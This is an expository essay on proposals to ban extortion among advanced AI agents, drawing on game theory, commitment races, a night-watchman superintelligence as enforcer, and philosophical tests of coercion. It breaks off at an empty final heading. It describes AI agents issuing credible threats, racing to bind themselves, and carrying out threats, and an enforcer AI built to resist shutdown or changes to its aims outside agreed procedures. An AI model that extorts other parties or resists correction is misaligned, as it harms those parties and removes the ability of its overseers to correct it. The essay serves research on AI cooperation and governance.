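# Banning threats and extortion among advanced AI agents

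## The proposed rule and the ideas needed to judge it

Extortion is the use of a threat to get something to which the threatener has no independent claim. Criminal law forbids it between people. Some proposals for a world with very capable AI systems would also forbid it between those systems and between the states that deploy them. Under these proposals, one body stronger than all the others would enforce a short list of prohibitions, including a ban on extortion. Judging such a rule requires a few concepts from game theory.

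Suppose two AI agents, A and B, share a data centre. B keeps an archive that it values for its own sake, and A can wipe it. A tells B that it will wipe the archive at midnight unless B hands over part of its computing budget. The archive is worth 100 to B, and the share of the budget A demands is worth 30 to either agent. A would gain nothing from wiping the archive and would lose 5, in effort and in lost business with B.

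### The parts of a threat

A's message contains a demand (the transfer), a harm (the loss of the archive) and a condition that ties the harm to refusal. It must also be credible, meaning that B has some reason to think A would do what it said.

B has a reason to pay only if it expects payment to make A less likely to wipe the archive. Let p be the chance of losing the archive if B refuses, and q the chance if B pays. Paying is worthwhile for B when 100(p − q) is greater than 30, so payment has to lower the risk by more than 30 percentage points. Many threats therefore need an accompanying promise. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set out much of the theory used here in *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960. In a later chapter he points out that a government cannot bring spies into the open by threatening relentless pursuit unless it also promises immunity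 to those who come forward.

Credibility is harder to get. If B refuses and midnight comes, A can wipe the archive and end up at −5 or do nothing and end up at 0, and it won't get the payment either way. B can work this out in advance and refuse. A can foresee the refusal, so it has no reason to send the message. For Schelling, an announcement is a threat if the speaker would prefer not to carry it out when the time came. He preferred the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway, though which announcements count as threats remains in dispute.

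A can solve this problem by changing its own incentives before B decides. It could deposit 6 with a third party who, if B refuses, returns the money only if A wipes the archive. At midnight A would then lose 5 by wiping the archive and 6 by leaving it alone, so it would wipe it. Any penalty above 5 would work. If B knows about the deposit, it pays, because it would lose 30 by paying and 100 by refusing, and A never bears the cost of wiping the archive. The deposit is a commitment, meaning that it binds A's future conduct in a way others can rely on. Schelling lists several other ways to make a commitment, such as staking a reputation, handing the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat, or driving too fast to stop. He also says that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to smash into an old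 one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it.

Commitments can go wrong. If B has bound itself never to pay, or fails to notice the deposit, A wipes the archive, which benefits nobody. This is an executed threat. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed, both parties would like to undo the commitment behind it. But a commitment firm enough to persuade B will usually be too firm to undo.

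### Chicken and the disagreement point

When both sides can bind themselves, the situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each cell in the table shows A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **A stands firm** | 10, 0 | −90, −90 |

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) analyses a game of this form, in which two parties each decide whether to claim an asset or defer. It has three equilibria, or patterns of play from which neither party gains by departing alone. A stands firm and B yields, B stands firm and A yields, or both choose at random. If the prize is V and each party loses c in a collision, each stands firm in the random equilibrium with probability V/(V + c). With the numbers in the table, that probability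 is 10 per cent, so they collide 1 per cent of the time. In Myerson's own example, the prize is 99 and each party loses 1 in a fight, so each claims 99 per cent of the time and they fight about 98 per cent of the time. Collisions are rarer when they are more harmful, but with either set of numbers the average payoff in the random equilibrium is exactly zero, because the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains from the prize.

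A shared expectation about who should yield avoids this, and Myerson interprets property rights as expectations of that kind. The other way to settle the game is commitment. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other driver's best option is to swerve. But if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. The contest to commit first is called a commitment race, and it is one of the main reasons for proposing a ban.

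Threats also matter in bargaining that ends peacefully, because they change the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Before A's message, both agents would get 0 if they failed to agree, but once A has bound itself, A would get −5 and B −100. Schelling points out that in the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash, a threat therefore need not demand a specific amount. Nash's solution selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If B transfers an amount t, A gains t + 5 and B gains 100 − t, and the product is largest at t = 47.5. So by Nash's rule, A would get more than the 30 it originally asked for by committing to wipe the archive unless the two agents reach some agreement, without naming an amount.

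### How AI agents could bind themselves

People have trouble making commitments that others can check. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä reviews the ways AI systems might do better and finds weaknesses in all of them.

Agents could show each other their source code. A program could then cooperate only if the other program is committed to doing the same. But systems that come out of large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and an agent could tamper with its surroundings before letting others inspect it. Agents could also pay to jointly build a much larger system that would examine their intentions and vouch for them. That might work even for opaque agents, but it could cost more than they gain from the agreements it makes possible.

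Simple automatic devices are easier to inspect. Leskelä mentions the Soviet control systems that could presumably have launched a nuclear strike on sensor readings alone. Such devices are rigid, and they work as intended only if their builders foresaw the circumstances. They also have to be public to deter anyone, but the Soviet authorities said little about theirs.

An AI could also delegate. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, describes an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Some tools for binding software are already in use. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues describe cryptographic ones and cite numerous studies in which these devices coordinated algorithmic agents against opponents with a financial motive to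 cheat.

Leskelä thinks firmer commitments are likely to help cooperation more than extortion, because most ways of proving one's intentions need some work from the other side, and the target of a threat has good reason not to do that work. Human institutions also favor cooperation in this way. For example, no lawyer will draft an enforceable contract that obliges a kidnapper to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they suit destruction better than complicated trade. The exception is broad, since a threat may need only a switch that wipes an archive when a payment fails to arrive. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that credible commitments could make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in demands that cannot all be met.

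Leskelä suggests in a footnote that agents who share a system for verifying commitments might build a principle of non-aggression into it, so that nobody could use it for extortion. Most participants could have reason to accept this modest ban, but it would not restrict an agent with a private commitment device.

### From the singleton to the night watchman

A ban that binds every agent needs an enforcer. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton, and each could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But a bad singleton would harm the whole world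 at once, with no rival states to overtake it or take in its emigrants, and it might last forever.

Bostrom allows that a superintelligent singleton could stay almost out of sight, as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". The rest of this report uses "enforcer" in a similar sense, to mean a body or AI system strong enough to impose a short list of prohibitions on every other agent, and limited to that list. The limit has to come from its mandate, since an agency strong enough to stop any war would presumably be strong enough to levy taxes too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such power could arise without that limit. The first project to build artificial general intelligence might gain so large a lead that it became a de facto world government, and by default its governing board would have final authority over what its systems did.

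In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center sketches an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose duties would include preventing extortion. The name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous, which protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone. Neyman imagines a world in which the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, progress is sudden, and researchers have learned to build systems they can trust to pursue the intended goals. The leading powers would then agree on a written list of duties, build a system to carry them out, and let each other verify that it contains no back door.

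Most of the duties concern large-scale force. The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and major bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to states. It would watch the world closely enough to do this, block or audit the training of rival superintelligences, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedures. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop premature claims to outer space and prevent early developments, such as dictatorships that AI keeps in power, from becoming permanent.

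The last item on the list is preventing "underhanded negotiation tactics", a term Neyman does not define. He gives extortion as an example: when the United States negotiates with Muslim countries, it should not be able to make them sign by threatening to draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad. This is very different from invasions and viruses, because the drawings would be easy to make, would injure no one physically, and would hurt only because of what the other side holds sacred. A reader objects in a comment under the post that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage to change what the other party does.

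Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a reason to want such a clause anyway. If groups threaten one another and carry out some of the threats, the outcomes those groups most want to avoid could come about, and the future could lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing. Forethought adds that threats might be quite hard to prevent.

Neyman suggests having a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI help decide unclear cases, as courts do for statutes. The system itself could also simulate such a panel, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. This bargain fits poorly with a ban on extortion, since the more a country could do to the others, the more say it would have over what counts as extortion. Changing the night watchman's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the major powers. The text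 should not name those powers, because the United States and China may no longer matter in a hundred years.

Another comment under the post is about the disagreement point. War is now the last resort behind every negotiation between states. If the night watchman rules out war, what replaces it matters a great deal. On Earth, the replacement might be existing property rights without war, but in space there are no existing property rights to start from.

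### Three versions of the ban

A ban on extortion can forbid agents from making threats. A would then break the rule as soon as it sent its message, whether or not it was bluffing and whether or not B complied. Neyman's example suggests this kind of ban, since it concerns what the United States may say in a negotiation. The enforcer would have to decide whether statements, including hints, count as threats.

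A different rule would let A make the threat but forbid A to carry it out. The enforcer would intervene if A tried to wipe the archive. If B could count on that, the disagreement point would stay at 0 for both agents and B would have no reason to pay. For the archive, a general ban on destroying other agents' property would have the same effect. No similar general ban covers the drawings. To stop that threat from being carried out, the enforcer would have to forbid pictures that the same people would otherwise be free to make.

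The ban could also target only the profit. The enforcer would make A return whatever B had paid, but would not interfere with the message or the wiping. An agent that expects to return the money has little reason to threaten, though one that has already committed to carrying out its threat may still do the damage.

The versions come apart even in the simple case.

| What happens after A's message | Ban on issuing | Ban on carrying out | Ban on profiting |
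|---|---|---|---|
| B pays and A leaves the archive alone | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| B refuses and A backs down | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| B refuses and A wipes the archive | Breach | Breach | No breach |

An enforcer could adopt one of these rules or combine them. Would any of them reduce the number of executed threats and the damage they do? Could an enforcer apply them to agents who have strong reasons to disguise their actions? Which agents would gain from them at the expense of others?

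## The case for a ban: executed threats and commitment races

The argument for banning extortion among powerful AI agents has five premises:

1. Powerful agents will be able to make commitments that others believe.
2. Some of them will gain by using those commitments to threaten others.
3. Some threats will fail, and the agents that made them will carry them out.
4. The executed threats will do great harm.
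5. A common rule could prevent most of that harm at an acceptable cost.

Most of this is a forecast, and the support for it comes mainly from game theory and moral philosophy.

### Why agents would carry out some of their threats

Today's AI agents can make promises that they have no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (2026) defines a class of such promises and proposes ways to measure how often agents make them. An agent that promises to check something overnight may have nothing to start it running again, whereas one that offers to review a file once the user sends it can do so because the user's message will restart it. Developers would still have to give agents the ability to make firm commitments, unless agents learned to build it themselves.

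According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the easiest commitment to build is probably an unconditional one by a single agent, which only needs some way to change its own incentives or options. Conditional commitments are usually harder because the agent has to bind itself to more complex behaviour, but they are also more powerful because they can support precise promises and threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, where victims have more reason to pay a hacker who can commit to restoring their data. It also warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them over to AI agents.

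An agent with this ability can profit from threats even if most of them fail. In the data centre example, A gains 30 if B pays, and loses 5 if B refuses and A wipes the archive. Suppose A makes the same threat to many agents like B, and a share r of them refuse. A then earns 30(1 − r) − 5r per threat on average, which is positive if r is below 6/7. If five targets out of six refused, A would collect 30 from the one that paid and lose 25 by wiping the other archives. A would gain 5 overall, and the five targets that refused would lose 500 between them.

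Executed threats come from mistaken expectations about how other agents will respond. Some theorists hold that rational agents would ignore threats, but this deters only a threatener who expects to be ignored. When harm takes few resources to inflict, making a threat is worthwhile even if the target will probably refuse.

### What executed threats could cost

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether people who disagree about morality could still reach a very good future by trading. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob could start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both would think the world had improved. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way, while a minority who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies within reach.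 Each group would get almost everything it wanted.

Threats could undo this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will then spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. Alice could also threaten to withhold something Bob values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are less worried about this, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources. They add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so those people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

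A footnote to the essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series to which it belongs, contains a short calculation of the damage. Suppose executed threats use up a share s of all resources, the rest produces as much good as possible, and a unit of bad weighs w times as much as a unit of good. As a fraction of the best possible future, the value is

(1 − s) − ws.

If s is 1 per cent and w is 1, the value is 0.98. The future loses 0.01 because that 1 per cent of resources produces nothing good, and another 0.01 because it produces something bad. If w is 100, the value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the future is worse than nothing.

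The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the weight. MacAskill estimates the weight at roughly 4 to 10, based on draft work, which gives a loss of between 5 and 11 points. But the calculation assumes that all resources not spent on threats go to the best possible use, whereas he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If the other 99 per cent of resources produced only a tenth of their potential value, a weight of 10 would be enough to cancel all of that value.

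The answer also depends on how goods and bads add up. On some moral views, value has a ceiling, so beyond a certain point more good things add almost nothing. Some of these views subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Others count the two separately, so extra goods can't make up for bads once the goods have reached their limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through the possibilities, assuming that executed threats take a small but meaningful share of resources. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve.

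| The correct moral view | Prospects for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, bads subtracted from goods, similar weights | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, bads subtracted from goods, bads much heavier | Unlikely |
| Ceiling on goods, bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may be negative |
| No ceiling, similar weights | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, bads much heavier | Unlikely |

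Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats deserves a serious effort, even a costly one. But the 1 per cent figure is only a supposition. They say they have not looked into threats in depth and that there is very little public writing on them, partly because learning about the topic may make people more likely to make threats.

### Could the parties agree on a rule?

Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether all parties could accept a legal system that reliably prevented value-destroying threats, or whether such a system would last. They note that existing law does not prohibit all such threats. Their argument supports the claim that the harm could be large much better than it supports the claim that a common rule could prevent it.

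Some earlier models, described in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), give reason for more optimism. In these models, an agent binds itself to choose from only some of its possible actions. In some games, an agent that rules out its own threats this way leads others to cooperate, and everyone does better. Such an agent would willingly accept a ban, at least on its own threats. But this does not work in every game, and it does not restrain an agent that does better by threatening.

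The timing of a ban could matter too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. A ban on extortion could be one of them. Countries that don't know which of them will end up with the best means of hurting the others might all agree to give up extortion. Once one of them knows it has the advantage, it would be giving up something valuable by agreeing. The drawback of an early agreement is that the parties would have to write the rule before they knew what kinds of threat AI agents could make.

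### How a commitment race works

Commitment races could lead even very capable agents to carry out threats. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, starts with agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. They don't care how a situation came about, even if another agent created a danger on purpose.

Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten another agent if they think it might give in and won't retaliate. They will also give in to credible threats, unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can control the other, because the other will adapt to that commitment.

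Both agents therefore want to commit early. But waiting would give an agent time to learn about the world, study the other agent and think about which commitments are wise. The race cuts that time short, so even an intelligent agent can make a commitment it would have rejected after more thought. If both agents do this, their commitments may clash.

Whether an agent commits "first" in a commitment race depends on whether it knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on which commitment comes earlier in time. An agent could yield today to a commitment that it predicts another will make tomorrow. This gives agents a reason to avoid learning about each other, as well as a reason to hurry.

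Agents that mean to be fair can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

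The two standards can lead to different divisions. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every unit equally, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to about 117, and each sees the other's claim as bullying.

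Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AIs. An AI could make a devastating commitment by changing its code, while few people can bind themselves for life. Others might also find the AI's commitment easier to believe and have fewer ways to retaliate. He expects reputation to restrain AIs less, and notes that people do fight this way where there is no authority over them. He calls his claims strong, vague and "weakly held", and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one, though in 2020 he added that he considered it among the most important things to think about.

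### Two demands that cannot both be met

A commitment race can do damage even if neither side threatens to hurt the other. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and each binds itself to a demand of 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each, but if both demand 60, the deal fails and both get nothing.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
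|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken. If A can show B that it has bound itself to demanding 60, B's best reply is to demand 40. If neither can do so in time, one equilibrium has both choosing at random between 60 and 40. Let p be the probability that the other side demands 60. Demanding 60 earns 60(1 − p) on average, and demanding 40 earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. The two are equal when 10(1 − p) = 40p, so p = 0.2. The deal fails in the 4 per cent of cases where both agents demand 60.

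Now suppose each agent has also committed to punishing the other if the deal fails, so that both get a payoff of −100. The condition becomes 10(1 − p) = 140p, which gives p = 1/15. Both agents then demand 60 in one case out of 225, or about 0.4 per cent. As in the earlier game of Chicken, agents take the risk less often when the worst outcome is more harmful.

These numbers assume that each agent judges the other's behaviour correctly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops that assumption. In this model, two AIs first make commitments, then bargain using the procedures they have committed to. During the commitment phase they decide how much to learn about each other, and nothing guarantees that their beliefs are accurate or that they end up in equilibrium. Conflict could then be much more frequent than the calculation suggests.

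### Why conditional commitments may not end the race

Agents might try to avoid these collisions by making their demands depend on each other. B could adopt the rule "demand 60, unless A has already bound itself to 60, in which case demand 40". Such conditional commitments work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each commits to cooperate if the other does the same, mutual cooperation becomes stable.

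But A can also make its demand depend on B's rule. If A knows that B backs down whenever their demands clash, A will demand 60. And if A can tell whether B looked at A's commitment before choosing, A can adopt the rule "demand 60 from anyone who looked". B then gets a certain 40 if it looks. If it instead commits to 60 without looking, it gets 60 if A has settled for 40 and nothing otherwise. Committing blindly gives B more on average as long as B thinks the chance that A has committed to 60 is below one third. If A reasons in the same way, both commit to 60 and their demands clash.

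DiGiovanni describes a related reason for an agent to shut out information. Suppose Alice is planning a sophisticated bargaining procedure but can't yet bind herself to it. Bob might make a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will adapt to it. Alice can remove this incentive by closing the channel through which she would learn of his demand until her own commitment is ready. This is risky because Bob may be doing the same thing.

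As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out, conditional commitments may also require agents to reveal their strategies or their models' source code, and commitments built on different systems may not be compatible. An agent that fears extortion has an obvious reason to keep its code private.

### Slowing the race with a mandatory delay

*Boomerang* is a proposal to give agents time to take back hasty commitments. Agents would register them on a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body, which would record the time of each one. The basic protocol has three rules:

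1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period and becomes binding only afterwards.
2. During that period, the agent lodges a secret decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It submits a hash, a code that lets others check later that it hasn't changed the decision but doesn't reveal what it was. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has a reason to keep it secret.
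3. The decision may depend on what another agent decides, but only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.

For example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob does the same, because news of her commitment hasn't reached him yet. Without the protocol's delay, they would crash. With it, Alice's commitment becomes binding first, so Bob can lodge the decision "withdraw unless Alice withdraws". Alice has no reason to withdraw, so she drives straight and Bob swerves.

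A fourth rule lets them both do better. Bob may let Alice's decision depend on a commitment he makes later, and she may accept or decline. He offers to stop his car, declare publicly that she is the tougher driver, and pay her 1 if she stops too. She ends up with 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

If two agents dividing 100 units each hastily demanded 60, the protocol would prevent a collision by giving 60 to the agent that registered first and 40 to the other. *Boomerang* accepts this advantage because it aims to confine the race to the very beginning, when agents would still have a reason to be quick.

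The larger difficulty is that agents could make commitments outside the protocol. In a comment on the proposal, a reader objects that Alice would prefer an irrevocable commitment. The reply is that she loses nothing by using the protocol, because her commitment becomes binding before Bob's and his decision can't sway her. But Bob still has a reason to cheat, because if he makes an immediate, irrevocable commitment outside the system while Alice's is still tentative, she has to withdraw. He might also announce his decision and pay a reliable intermediary to submit it for him, which would make it credible too early.

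The protocol therefore needs someone to hinder or penalise commitments made outside it. *Boomerang* suggests that users of the system could penalise them, but notes that every user would prefer to leave the burden to others. An enforcer could do it instead, but would then have to police fast commitments in general, including many that contain no threat, which is a much wider task than preventing extortion.

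### Races that a threat ban would leave running

A ban on extortion would remove one reason for AIs to race to make commitments. Kokotajlo's two AIs rewrote themselves to punish bullies because they expected to meet some. If they had trusted an enforcer to deal with bullies, they would have had less need to commit to punishing bullies themselves.

The ban would not stop agents from making incompatible demands. An agent that insists on 60 units and will otherwise walk away has not threatened to do anything except refuse a deal. An agent could also make a commitment that contains no demand, such as binding itself to settle a particular star system whatever anyone else does. If another agent has made the same commitment, the two will come into conflict even though neither has threatened the other. Since unconditional commitments are the easiest kind for a single agent to make, a ban on threats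 could lead agents to use them more.

A ban could even make failed deals more common. The table shows how changing the result of a clash affects the random equilibrium of the 60–40 game.

| Result when both demand 60 | Payoff to each | Chance that each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each punishes the other | −100 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| The deal fails | 0 | 20% | 4% | 4 |
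| Each makes a limited deduction | 20 | 33% | 11% | 6.7 |

If a ban replaced punishment with a simple failure to agree, clashes would be nine times as common and the average loss would triple. This holds only if the agents adjust their demands as precisely as the equilibrium requires. The two agents lose 300 units in total when a clash leads to punishment, compared with 100 when a deal fails. If miscalculation pushed the rate of punishing clashes above 1.3 per cent, the ban would reduce the average loss. The figures also leave out harm to anyone else. If A and B punished each other by hurting animals or people whose suffering counted for little in their decisions, the prospect of that harm would barely make them more cautious.

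The "limited deduction" row comes from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), which proposes that agents commit to roughly fair shares and punish excessive demands in proportion. If two agents each claim 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. If each claims 60 per cent, both end up with 20 per cent. Without the extra penalty, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk to itself, hoping to meet someone who asks for only 30.

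Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw. Agents might still benefit from yielding to one that committed to an extreme demand before knowing that anyone would yield, which could restart the race. The author now claims only that the rule would keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Even this would require agents to threaten to destroy part of each other's share, which a broad ban on threats would forbid.

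An enforcer could avoid the waste by dividing the 100 units equally whenever both agents demanded 60. But then demanding 60 would earn an agent 10 more than demanding 40 whatever the other agent did, so both would always demand 60. The enforcer would have to settle every such dispute, deciding who gets what as well as preventing conflict.

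## Telling threats from bargaining, offers and warnings

An enforcer that bans threats has to recognise them, and the wording of a message helps little. "Hand over the computing time or I will wipe your archive" and "Hand over the computing time and I will leave your archive alone" describe the same pair of outcomes. Any conditional proposal can be phrased either way, so a baker making an ordinary offer to sell bread could say "pay me or you get no bread".

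Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what its outcomes are compared with. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline, a hypothetical situation that fixes what "worse" and "better" mean. In the archive case, the baseline is easy to find because everyone expects A to leave other agents' property alone, and A ought to. Many other cases have more than one possible baseline.

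### Nozick's slave and Wertheimer's moral baseline

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his account, P coerces Q into not doing something when P, wanting to stop Q, tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and Q believes this and holds back partly for that reason. On this account, a robber whose victim refuses to pay has not coerced the victim. That would be a strange limit for a ban meant to prevent threats from being carried out, and Kiener notes that many theorists reject it.

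Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat the slave at all, or own him. Nozick resolves the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the owner has threatened him.

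The same rule can also favour the normal course of events. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day demands a disagreeable task as well as the money. Suppose morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs. The addict would prefer the usual sale to no sale, so by Nozick's rule the supplier's demand is a threat too.

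Critics have objected to giving the recipient's preferences so much weight, since a customer who is used to a discount would also rather keep it. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed instead comparing the proposal with the recipient's situation without the proposer's contribution.

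Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) defends a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that different questions call for different baselines, but thinks that whether a proposal is wrongful, or reduces the target's responsibility, depends on what the target has a right to. This separates an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" from one who says "do your job or I will fire you", although the consequence is the same. Wertheimer also requires that the target be entitled to give in. Someone who kills a person to save their own flowers from trampling can't plead coercion, though someone who damages a car to save their own arm perhaps can. This second condition matters for judging the target, and a ban aimed at threateners could leave it out.

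A moral baseline requires somebody to settle what each party owes the others before anyone can say who has threatened whom. The debate about markets shows how easily this step can assume the answer. Defenders of free markets often say voluntary exchange can't be coercive because coercion requires a violation of rights. The legal economist Robert Hale took the opposing view, arguing that property is coercive because the state helps owners exclude everyone else. *Are markets coercive?* (2026) criticises both views. A companion essay, also called *Are Markets Coercive?*, objects that on Hale's reasoning a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it.

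Unlike a court, agents that want to divide unclaimed star systems have very little existing law to consult. John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others offers one baseline, but two agents with different uses for a star system could disagree about what is enough.

### Four tests

Suppose a proposer says "do X, or I will do H", where H is something the target dislikes. There are at least four ways to decide whether this is a threat.

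- On the expectation test, it is a threat if H would leave the target worse off than the expected course of events without the proposal.
- On the entitlement test, it is a threat if H would leave the target with less than others owe it.
- On the leverage test, it is a threat if the proposer would not choose H except to win concessions, from this target or from others.
- On the absence test, it is a threat if the target would prefer that the proposer had never existed.

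The leverage test follows Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. The absence test is similar to Frankfurt's subtraction and to Moorhouse and MacAskill's description of Bob's position after Alice threatens to mistreat animals. A's message about the archive is a threat on all four tests, provided that B gets little else of value from A, but the tests give different results in other cases.

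| Proposal | Expectation | Entitlement | Leverage | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller will walk away unless the buyer pays more | No, unless the buyer was counting on the old price | No | Yes, if the buyer's last offer would still leave a profit | No |
| Workers will strike unless the firm raises pay | Yes | Only if their contract or the law rules out a strike | Yes | No |
| Customers will boycott a firm unless it changes a policy | Yes | No | Yes, unless they would leave anyway out of disgust | No |
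| A country will impose a tariff unless another changes a law | Yes | Only if a treaty rules out the tariff | Yes, unless it wants the tariff for its own sake | Usually no |
| A blackmailer will publish a true secret unless the victim pays | Yes, unless the secret was coming out anyway | Only if the victim has a right to privacy | Usually yes | Yes |
| A passer-by will not throw a rope to a drowning swimmer without a huge fee | Yes, if people normally help for nothing | Only if there is a duty to rescue | Yes, if the passer-by would otherwise help | No |
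| A government will publish offensive drawings unless another signs a treaty | Yes | No, if states are free to publish them | Yes | Only if the two have little useful business |

The leverage test would classify most haggling as extortion. Suppose a good is worth 50 to its seller and a buyer offers 70. If the seller holds out for 80, it risks losing a profit of 20, which makes sense only if refusing might bring a better offer. The expectation test permits most sales but prohibits strikes and boycotts. It also gives an agent a reason to make harm routine. If A wiped a few of B's files every week, an offer to stop would no longer count as a threat.

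The entitlement test has the opposite fault, because it doesn't count the drawings as a threat if the law permits them. It also leaves the swimmer's case open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that throwing someone overboard would violate their rights, but refusing an easy rescue might not. If refusing doesn't violate the swimmer's rights, the passer-by can demand an exorbitant fee without making a threat. The philosopher Joel Feinberg would still call some proposals of this kind coercive, since they leave the target no acceptable choice. A ban based on his view would cover exploitation as well as extortion.

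The absence test fits the table best, since it permits sales, strikes and boycotts but still prohibits blackmail. However, it also permits extortion by an agent that is useful to its victim in other ways. If trade with the United States benefits the Muslim countries more than the drawings would hurt them, they would not prefer that the United States did not exist, so the test would permit its threats. The test also prohibits some honest offers from rivals. A competitor that offers to stay out of town for a fee may have planned to open there anyway, but the local shopkeeper would still prefer that it had never existed.

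One could narrow the absence test by asking whether the target would prefer that the proposer had been unable to make this particular proposal. Under that test, the Muslim countries would have a complaint about the drawings. But a firm would also prefer that its workers had been unable to strike, so the narrower test loses the main advantage of the original.

Some philosophers define coercion without a baseline. Kiener describes Scott Anderson's view that one person coerces another by using a significant difference in power to limit what the other can do. This gives an enforcer something to measure, but when one party is far stronger, many of its dealings with the other limit what the other can do.

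### The paradox of blackmail

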